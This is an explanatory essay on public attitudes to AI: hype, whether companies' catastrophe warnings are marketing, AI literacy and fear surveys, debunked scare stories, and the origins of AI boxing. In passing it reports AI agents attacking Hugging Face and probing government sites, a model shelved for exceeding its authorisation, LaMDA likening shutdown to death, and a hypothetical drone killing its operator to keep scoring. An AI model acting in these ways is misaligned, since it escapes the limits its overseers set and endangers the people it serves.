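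The claim probably raised expectations, but few customers could have discovered its shortcomings by using Astra. Someone who asks Astra to fill in a spreadsheet won't learn how it does on puzzle games. They would have to read the footnote or an article like TNW's, and then decide whether to blame OpenAI, the test or AI companies in general. Readers of such articles learned about the shortcomings from journalists, whereas participants in the chatbot experiments learned about the chatbot's mistakes by seeing the correct answers.

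### Too weak or too powerful?

Doubt about AI's quality and fear of its power can both appear in a survey as distrust, but they rest on nearly opposite beliefs about what AI can do. A person who distrusts a robot lawyer, for example, has the first kind of distrust, because they expect it to lose their case.

Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers who tested the "AI" label, gave Rogelberg both explanations. He said shoppers ask why they need AI in a coffee maker, which is a doubt about usefulness. He also thought AI threatened people's sense of what it means to be human, because "Nothing's supposed to be more intelligent than us." His experiments measured emotional trust, which either reaction could lower.

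Other experiments suggest that people don't always trust a system more when they think it is more competent. Von Felten and colleagues describe research by Markus Langer and others in which people thought the same system was more competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer". In some uses, the "AI" label also made people trust the system less. Their lower trust can't have come only from a belief that AI doesn't work.

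The experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined support the same conclusion. In those published since 2020, people judged AI's performance about as favourably as the alternative, but still felt slightly negative about it. People also resisted AI more when it acted with a lot of autonomy than when they kept more control. *Not all AI is created equal*, published by Esade, the business school where Valenzuela works, reports that people's trust rises considerably when they can override an AI's decisions. Wanting to be able to overrule software is far milder than fearing unrestrained AI, but both concern control, and a better product would not necessarily remove either.

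Exaggeration can therefore make some people more afraid of AI and others less. Someone who believes that Astra has nearly mastered unfamiliar problems may fear it more than the evidence warrants. Someone who learns about the 62.7% may decide that AI is mostly advertising and worry less about losing control of it. Another person may worry more, reasoning that a company willing to choose the flattering number would also choose flattering safety results. OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so readers who dismissed the scores as salesmanship also had to decide whether to believe the warning.

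## Are AI companies' warnings of catastrophe a form of advertising?

The leaders of several AI companies say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, whereas most companies play down the dangers of what they sell. Some critics think these warnings are a kind of advertising. They argue that the warnings can impress customers and investors, steer governments towards rules that suit the companies, and draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Some of these claims may be true and others false.

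### The accusation

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. For example, a writer who warns that an app can control people's minds is repeating the maker's pitch to advertisers. Vinsel mainly criticized academics and journalists. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the page for a podcast about his idea, applies it to the industry and jokes that people who say a technology could ruin us all are selling something.

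Frightening claims may also attract investors. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects Vinsel's term with the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that Meta attracts money by exaggerating its power to make people buy things. Similarly, an AI system that could overpower humanity could presumably do a lot of profitable office work. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is blunter, calling "existential risk" the marketing department of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

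Warnings also invite regulation, which large companies can often afford more easily than small ones. When an industry bends the rules to its own benefit, this is called regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks only for regulation that would favor his company, such as making rivals adopt tests Anthropic already runs. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, sees a similar strategy across the industry. She says in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear has made it untenable for companies to oppose all regulation, so they try to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

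In a 2023 article for Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender complained that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction. Its title urged readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite the article for the view that talk of speculative dangers diverts attention from proven ones and suits technology companies. A company that sells biased software, for example, would presumably rather discuss a distant disaster than current complaints about its product. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel similarly criticises academics who deplore the harm technology does but too often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet.

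### Warnings older than the companies

People were warning about powerful AI long before anyone could profit from it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic. Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, before he had a company of his own to promote. Marketing departments therefore probably didn't invent the fear, but a company can still use an old and sincere idea to sell something.

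Many scientists outside the companies share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton had just left Google so he could speak freely. Hoes and Gilardi also cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reached human level.

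Academics have interests too, since alarming research can bring them funding and fame, and they don't all agree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed it while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. His example shows that a leading expert can reject the warnings, but also that a company can promote its AI without them.

The claim about investors has a timing problem. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation for why investment and talk of extinction grew together: ChatGPT first caused a rush of investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried. The paper also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract from present harms.

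Frightening the public can also be bad for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from March in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that the companies' chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Several of those executives privately told Axios they were nervous that the backlash could become a movement to ban AI. This backlash is a reason to doubt that the warnings are advertising, but a warning can put off voters and still impress investors, who may take a prediction that AI will replace office workers as an estimate of the market's size.

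On regulatory capture, Lawfare, a website about law and national security, points out that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to make life easier for smaller companies that are not building the most advanced models. This counts against the idea that he wants rules to crush start-ups, but it doesn't answer Karpf's complaint about Anthropic's advantage over its large rivals.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

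In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, because AI was close to automating AI research. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, and that both companies welcomed the letter.

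So many signatures from competing firms are hard to explain as one company's marketing. Many signatories probably also own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But they asked for less than Gold's headline suggests. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI, not to slow AI down now. Signing therefore required little sacrifice from the employees, especially once their employers had approved. The signatories also blamed competition for the companies' reluctance to slow down alone, which may be true but also gives the companies a convenient reason to carry on.

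Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's test agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

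His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Smartmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje*, the evaluators would have their own passes and laptops and could publish their findings without censorship by the company. That is a real concession, since they could find something embarrassing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same.

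Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because governments require it, while Anthropic would be letting its evaluators in voluntarily. Karpf also asks who would pay them. If they earned far less than the engineers working beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned as much, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company.

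The other two steps depended on rivals and governments, so Anthropic could support them without slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value, but notes that others read the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market flotation. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* confirms that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a flotation. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

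After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took steps that cost it more than publishing an essay would. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

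Delays like these use up time and money in a race where a few weeks can matter. But OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a company in that position has to worry about lawsuits and regulators even if it doesn't believe in catastrophe. The August pause was also short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

A sceptic could add that a model which ignores its limits is a faulty product, and that withholding it can be good publicity. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, because of fears about misuse. The decision attracted worldwide attention, and OpenAI released the full version nine months later.

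### Telling a sincere warning from a strategic one

An action is evidence that a company is sincere only if a sincere company would be more likely to take it than a calculating one. Suppose a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If a sincere company has a 90% chance of publishing an essay warning of catastrophe and a calculating one has an 80% chance, the essay should raise the reader's confidence that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If a sincere company has a 30% chance of shelving a finished model and a calculating one has a 10% chance, the shelving should raise that confidence from 50% to 75%.

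These numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree about OpenAI. If someone thinks almost any company would withhold a model that might get it sued, they would raise the 10% to nearly 30% and learn almost nothing from the shelving.

Emails and board minutes, which sometimes come out in lawsuits, would be better evidence than public statements because they could show whether executives discuss the danger among themselves. The executives' private comments to Axios don't settle this, because they were about a public backlash rather than the technology.

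A company that fears its own product should accept some rules that hurt it, so lobbying is another test of its warnings. Birnbaum reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the AI billionaires who had spent tens of millions of dollars to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. This spending is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings, although a company's president and its safety researchers may disagree.

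A company's refusal to back the most drastic rules is weaker evidence that its warnings are advertising. Smartmania describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and halt the development of advanced models until a new federal regulator existed. Someone who sincerely fears catastrophe could still oppose it. Amodei, for instance, argues that giving up the technology would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

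The most useful evidence may come later, when attention has moved on. A strategic explanation would be harder to believe if Anthropic's evaluators published a damaging report and kept their access, and easier to believe if Anthropic removed them or weakened the arrangement after going public.

A warning can also be both sincere and strategic. Amodei writes that Anthropic set out to prove that a careful company can succeed commercially and to make AI companies compete on safety. By his account, then, safety is supposed to help sell the product. Quartz similarly read an earlier essay of his on AI's dangers as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement. People can sincerely hold beliefs that they profit from, but they have less reason to question those beliefs.

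An executive may sincerely fear a disaster that never happens, or exaggerate a danger for money and still turn out to be right. To judge whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet, we have to look at what agents can do, because Amodei's motives are little help.

### What people think the companies want

Americans tend to attribute selfish motives to AI companies. CBS News (2026) reports that YouGov asked 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026 why AI companies and developers were encouraging people to use AI (margin of error ±2.7 points). Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make tasks simpler, so many people must have seen both selfish and generous motives.

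The question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. People who think a company wants power could dismiss its warnings as a trick, or believe them and trust the company even less. The survey can't separate these reactions, but its results fit the very low trust in AI company leaders that other polls have found.

Slowing down might improve the companies' reputation. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an online survey of 1,000 adults from August 2026, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. 55% said this would increase their trust in the models, as did 72% of those who used AI every day. The sample was not random, and people are poor at predicting how much they will trust something. But if the respondents are even partly right, a pause could earn back some of the money it costs,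 which makes it weaker evidence that the companies' warnings are sincere.

### Do warnings from company leaders persuade people?

Researchers have tested the content of warnings about AI more often than the effect of who gives them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of warnings from company leaders. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a message to show how they feel about each part. In July 2026, Engagious told groups of conservatives and liberals that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. The liberals found this fairly convincing, but the conservatives did not.

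In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible. This suggests that people find an actual event more persuasive than an executive's opinion, but the comparison is rough because these were focus groups and the script changed in other ways between the rounds.

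The warnings may also affect policy less than either side assumes. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

An earlier study tested whether news items and videos, including a video of Musk's warnings, made Americans and Dutch people more aware that AI might cause human extinction. *Paper Summary*, an account of the research, reports that awareness rose. But every participant saw a warning, so there was no comparison group, and someone who has just watched a video about extinction can easily guess what answer the researchers are looking for.

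People can also become more worried without hearing from a company. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two critics of the industry. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the general public, so other audiences might react differently.

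Even people who want more public concern about AI doubt that extinction is the best message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer problems such as lost jobs and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this view. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works. If they are right, extinction is an odd subject for a company to choose when its only aim is public support for regulation.

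The best experiments concern Hanna and Bender's complaint about distraction. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Hoes and Gilardi showed Americans and Britons headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

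The same headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

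This is good evidence that people can fear extinction without worrying less about other dangers. But the participants read five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Governments, unlike survey participants, also have to divide parliamentary committees' time and research budgets among different dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the effect on funding, regulation and political agendas as an open question. *Big bang, low bar* does note that officials were discussing existential risk from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

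## Does fear of AI come from not understanding it?

People who think the public worries too much about AI often blame ignorance. On this view, someone who knew how a chatbot produces its sentences would fear it no more than they fear a calculator. Scientists and officials have explained public resistance to nuclear power and genetically modified food in the same way. Researchers call this the deficit model, which holds that people distrust science because they know too little about it, so teaching them more should increase their trust.

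### Why researchers came to doubt the deficit model

The model is closely tied to the idea of scientific literacy, which likens knowing some science to being able to read or to knowing enough about politics to take part in a democracy. Bauer et al. (2007) point out that this idea supports demands for more science education but also suits decision makers who prefer to leave policy to experts, because an ignorant public seems to have no claim to be consulted.

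Simis (2016) sums up the model as "To know science is to love it". The model assumes that everyone will interpret the same facts in the same way, and that anyone who reasons well from them will end up supporting science.

A well-known British case shows how this can fail. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria, and the government stopped farmers there from selling their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but it lasted years. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers distrusted the scientists partly because of such mistakes and partly because the scientists ignored what farmers knew about how sheep graze, so a lesson on radiation would not have changed their minds.

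Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, concluded from a programme of research that a simple deficit model couldn't explain many of the results, because the importance of formal scientific knowledge depends on the situation. He still thought that scientifically literate people had a duty to fight ignorance.

In 2004, Sturgis and Allum tested the deficit model against the rival view that people's attitudes depend on what they know about the politics, economics and regulation surrounding science. They found that scientific knowledge clearly mattered, but in a more complicated way than the model assumes. Allum and other colleagues later combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found only a weak link between knowing more science and viewing it favourably.

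The link between knowledge and support can also reverse on particular subjects. In 1995 Geoffrey Evans and John Durant reported that Britons who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less supportive of morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos. AI could easily be another such subject.

### Less knowledge, more willingness to use AI

In an online survey of 301 people, 64% predicted that people who know more about AI would be keener to use it. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports these predictions and seven studies that mostly contradict them.

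The paper defines AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, and receptivity as how inclined a person is to use it. In all but the first study, participants took a multiple-choice test of 25 or 17 questions. The table covers the first six studies. The correlations come from the test statistics in the paper, and a negative correlation means people with lower literacy were more receptive.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with literacy |
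| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 countries | Share of people with favourable views of AI products | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools over the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people matched to the US population | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Favourable views of AI products | −0.07 |
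| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The comparison of countries gives the highest correlation but is the least direct. It measures literacy by indicators such as the number of people with AI-related job titles, which reveals little about what everyone else knows. Richer countries also tend to have more AI specialists and populations that are less enthusiastic about AI. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for each country's level of human development, the estimated effect of literacy shrank by about 40% but remained significant.

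Their explanation is that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical. Suppose an AI system predicts which jokes people will find funny. Someone who doesn't know how it works may think it has a sense of humour and be amazed, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in data is less impressed, much as a magic trick loses its charm once the audience sees how it works. In two of the studies, participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", which partly accounted for their greater receptivity.

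The seventh study tested the explanation by varying the tasks. Some of the 1,006 participants considered work that seems to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while others considered similar work that doesn't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People with lower literacy were again more receptive to AI for the first kind of task, but people with higher literacy were more receptive for the second, as the theory predicts.

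Careless answers could account for some of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on the test and land near the middle of the preference scale. If attentive people prefer a human, that middle score will look receptive to AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks to remove such participants from most of the studies, but they kept the 42% of undergraduates who failed the check in the main analysis. They report that the result was still significant when they excluded these students.

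The studies also measured what people already knew instead of teaching them anything, so they can't establish that a course on AI would make people less willing to use it.

### What the same research found about fear

People can be willing to use AI and still fear it, and one of the studies measured both. Its 1,000 online participants rated four fears, including that AI would turn against humans and that it would make them obsolete. Those with lower AI literacy were more afraid and thought AI was less capable, even though they were slightly more receptive to it.

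As the deficit model predicts, people with higher AI literacy tend to fear AI less, but the correlation is weak (−0.11). Differences in literacy account for only about 1% of the differences in fear. Someone who answered five more of the 17 literacy questions correctly would score, on average, less than half a point lower on the seven-point fear scale. That scale combines fear of a machine revolt with fear that people will lose touch with each other, so the link between literacy and fear of uncontrolled AI alone could be stronger or weaker.

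Tully and colleagues conclude that people with lower AI literacy are receptive to AI despite fearing it. Awe may help explain this, since something that seems to work by magic can be both attractive and alarming. Companies might then be tempted to keep customers amazed. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (American Marketing Association, 2025) includes a discussion question about where marketers should draw the line between exciting people about AI and misleading them.

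### Why other studies link knowledge with optimism

Many researchers have found that people who know more about AI like it more. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these studies. In one, people who knew more about AI thought automated decisions were fairer and more beneficial. In another, from Turkey, they had more positive attitudes to AI overall. Other studies link familiarity with AI and technical competence to greater trust.

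The conflict arises partly because researchers measure knowledge in different ways. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some test people, some ask them to rate themselves, and others assess a practical project. A self-rating partly measures confidence. Someone who enjoys new gadgets may welcome AI and rate themselves as knowledgeable without being able to explain how it works.

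Tully and colleagues tested 401 online workers and found that those who described themselves as readier to adopt new technology used AI more, while those who did better on a knowledge test used it less, even though the two scores tended to rise together. A researcher who treated comfort with technology as a sign of understanding would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used the test.

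Researchers also disagree about what people should know. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* describes a "critical" AI literacy, which includes judging whether a system suits its task. A course in this would teach people how AI fails, so the students who learned the most might become more worried about AI.

Some objections to AI don't rest on factual mistakes. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to rate some of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. How positively people saw each prospect depended almost entirely on its perceived benefits and risks, not on how likely they thought it was. Someone who doesn't want AI to judge court cases won't necessarily like the idea more after learning that it's feasible. Even so, Brauner and colleagues recommend improving AI literacy, the usual advice of the deficit model.

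Very little of this research concerns unrestrained AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications and were surprised that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies. They argue that support for AI depends on knowledge, but also on culture, ethics and trust in institutions. For example, a patient's trust in an AI diagnosis may depend on their trust in the health service.

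### The generation that claims to know most

If people feared AI because they didn't understand it, young Americans should be among the least worried. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how much they felt they knew about AI. The table compares their answers with their expectations for jobs and their concern about AI in general.

| Generation | Know a great deal or a good amount | Expect fewer job opportunities | Very or somewhat concerned about AI |
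| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 64% | 81% | 78% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 52% | 71% | 81% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 47% | 67% | 79% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 29% | 66% | 82% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 11% | 57% | 72% |

Pessimism about jobs rises steadily with self-rated knowledge, but general concern hardly changes except in the oldest group. Knowledge may not be the reason, however, because young people also have more of their working lives ahead of them. A retired person who knows nothing about AI may be unworried about jobs because they no longer need one. Among employed Gen Z adults, 26% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 30% of all workers.

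McClain and Park report a smaller age difference from Pew's June survey. About the same share of adults under 30 (73%) and adults aged 30 to 64 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 63% of those aged 65 or over. Two years earlier, 61% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, a smaller share than in the 30-to-64 group.

The change over time is harder to explain with the deficit model. In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues found that younger Americans were more optimistic about AI than older ones. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. After several years of using chatbots, they can hardly have understood AI less in 2026 than in 2022.

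They also tend to think they will need AI. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026. About half of those still at school thought they would have to know how to use AI in later study or work. But most respondents thought AI might have downsides, particularly for learning, and those with jobs trusted work done with AI less than work done only by humans.

Across all ages, people in the Quinnipiac poll who said they knew more about AI were both more concerned and more excited about it. Of those who claimed to know a great deal, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the first group, 44% were also very or somewhat excited, compared with 12% of the second. These groups contain only about 200 and 265 people, but both gaps are too large to be easily explained by chance.

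People who said they knew more about AI also had more definite views about who controls it. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 64% thought its development was controlled by people who did not represent their interests, and learning more about an industry can give people reasons to distrust it. Only 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything agreed, mostly because 69% of them said they didn't know enough to judge.

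Income also complicates these comparisons. In households earning more than $200,000 a year, 61% of people said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 52% expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In households earning less than $50,000, the figures were 42% and 26%. Better-off people may be optimistic because they understand AI, or because they expect to gain from it. Among workers, 62% of the richer group used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% of the poorer group. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and see whether their fear changed.

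### Do experts worry less?

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. The experts came from a list of authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences.

| View of AI | Public | Experts |
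| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
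| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge, so the first five rows are weaker evidence for the deficit model than they seem. People who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and those who do have well-paid work that depends on its success. That could explain why 76% of experts expected to benefit personally, whatever they knew about AI's effects on other people.

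Experts also disagree in ways that differences in knowledge can't easily explain. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was much smaller among the general public, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

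Experts and the public largely agree about the harms that AI already causes. Experts were at least as worried as the public about false information and bias, and 56% of them were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of adults, and the experts' knowledge of self-driving vehicles may have made them more pessimistic.

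The experts' general optimism doesn't show that they consider unrestrained AI a fantasy. A person can expect AI to benefit the country and still see a small chance of disaster, as many machine learning researchers do. The results also represent only the experts who replied in 2024, before the confirmed incidents of 2026.

### Facebook's chatbots and their "secret language"

Even someone who understands AI can believe a false report about it. Three widely shared stories seemed to show machines escaping human control, but all were misleading.

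In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published work on two chatbots that negotiated how to divide a set of books, hats and balls. The chatbots first learned from human conversations, then practised against each other to get better deals. This practice didn't reward them for using proper English, so their messages drifted into repetitive phrases such as "to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English.

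By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down its AI for inventing a language that humans couldn't understand. Some presented this as a narrow escape. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting down a dangerous machine. Fact-checkers and technology sites published corrections within days.

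The bots really had drifted away from English, but the headlines were wrong about why this happened and how dangerous it was. No pollster seems to have measured whether the story affected opinion, and Pew only began asking its yearly question about concern in 2021.

### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing LaMDA, a language model the company had built for conversation, to see whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. In June 2022 he shared this belief with the *Washington Post* and published an edited transcript in which LaMDA described being switched off as "exactly like death for me".

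The *Post* reported the claim as Lemoine's and quoted sceptics, but many people encountered the story as a headline about an AI that had come to life. Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his evidence and found it didn't support his claim. The company put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

Most AI researchers also rejected the claim. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, and Lemoine had asked LaMDA questions that assumed it was sentient. Its statements about fearing death were no better evidence of an inner life than what it said a year earlier, when Google demonstrated it speaking as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

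Lemoine knew far more about AI than most people who read about him, so ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for his mistake. He said his view of LaMDA was based on his religious beliefs.

The story had no visible effect on general concern about AI. Pew's measure of concern rose by one point between November 2021 and December 2022, six months after the story broke. Among adults under 30, concern fell from 31% to 29%. But Pew didn't ask people whether they thought AI could have feelings, so the story may have changed beliefs about that without making people more worried.

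### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator could forbid attacks. The operator's refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

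The society published a summary of the talk, and the story spread around the world in early June. Some headlines made it easy to think that a real person had died. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

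The drone story is no longer evidence now that it has been corrected, but the correction did not refute the argument behind it. The imaginary drone is an example of bad alignment because it pursues the goal its makers gave it points for instead of the one they intended. Someone who heard only that the story was false might wrongly conclude that researchers had also dismissed the problem.

The drone story's effect on opinion is impossible to isolate. Pew's measure of concern rose by at least 13 points in every age group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT spread rapidly in the same months, and leading scientists released their statement about the risk of extinction only days before the drone story appeared.

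## Where did the idea of AI boxing come from?

In the simplest version of AI boxing, the AI runs in a locked room on a computer with no network connection, and someone reads its answers on a screen. The person who decides whether to let it out is called the gatekeeper. Boxing is meant to limit what an AI can do even if alignment has failed, so it appeals to people who doubt that anyone could check an AI's goals in advance.

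The idea of AI boxing developed among mathematicians, engineers and science fiction readers, groups that often overlapped. They were arguing about how to confine a superintelligence decades before companies sold chatbots to the public.

### From a docile machine to a locked room

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes and later advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a paper usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under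 control".

This condition is strange because the machine is supposed to supply the method of control, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any independent way to restrain it. Gizmodo points out that writers who quote the passage almost always leave the condition out. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was hopeful about the technology, at least then.

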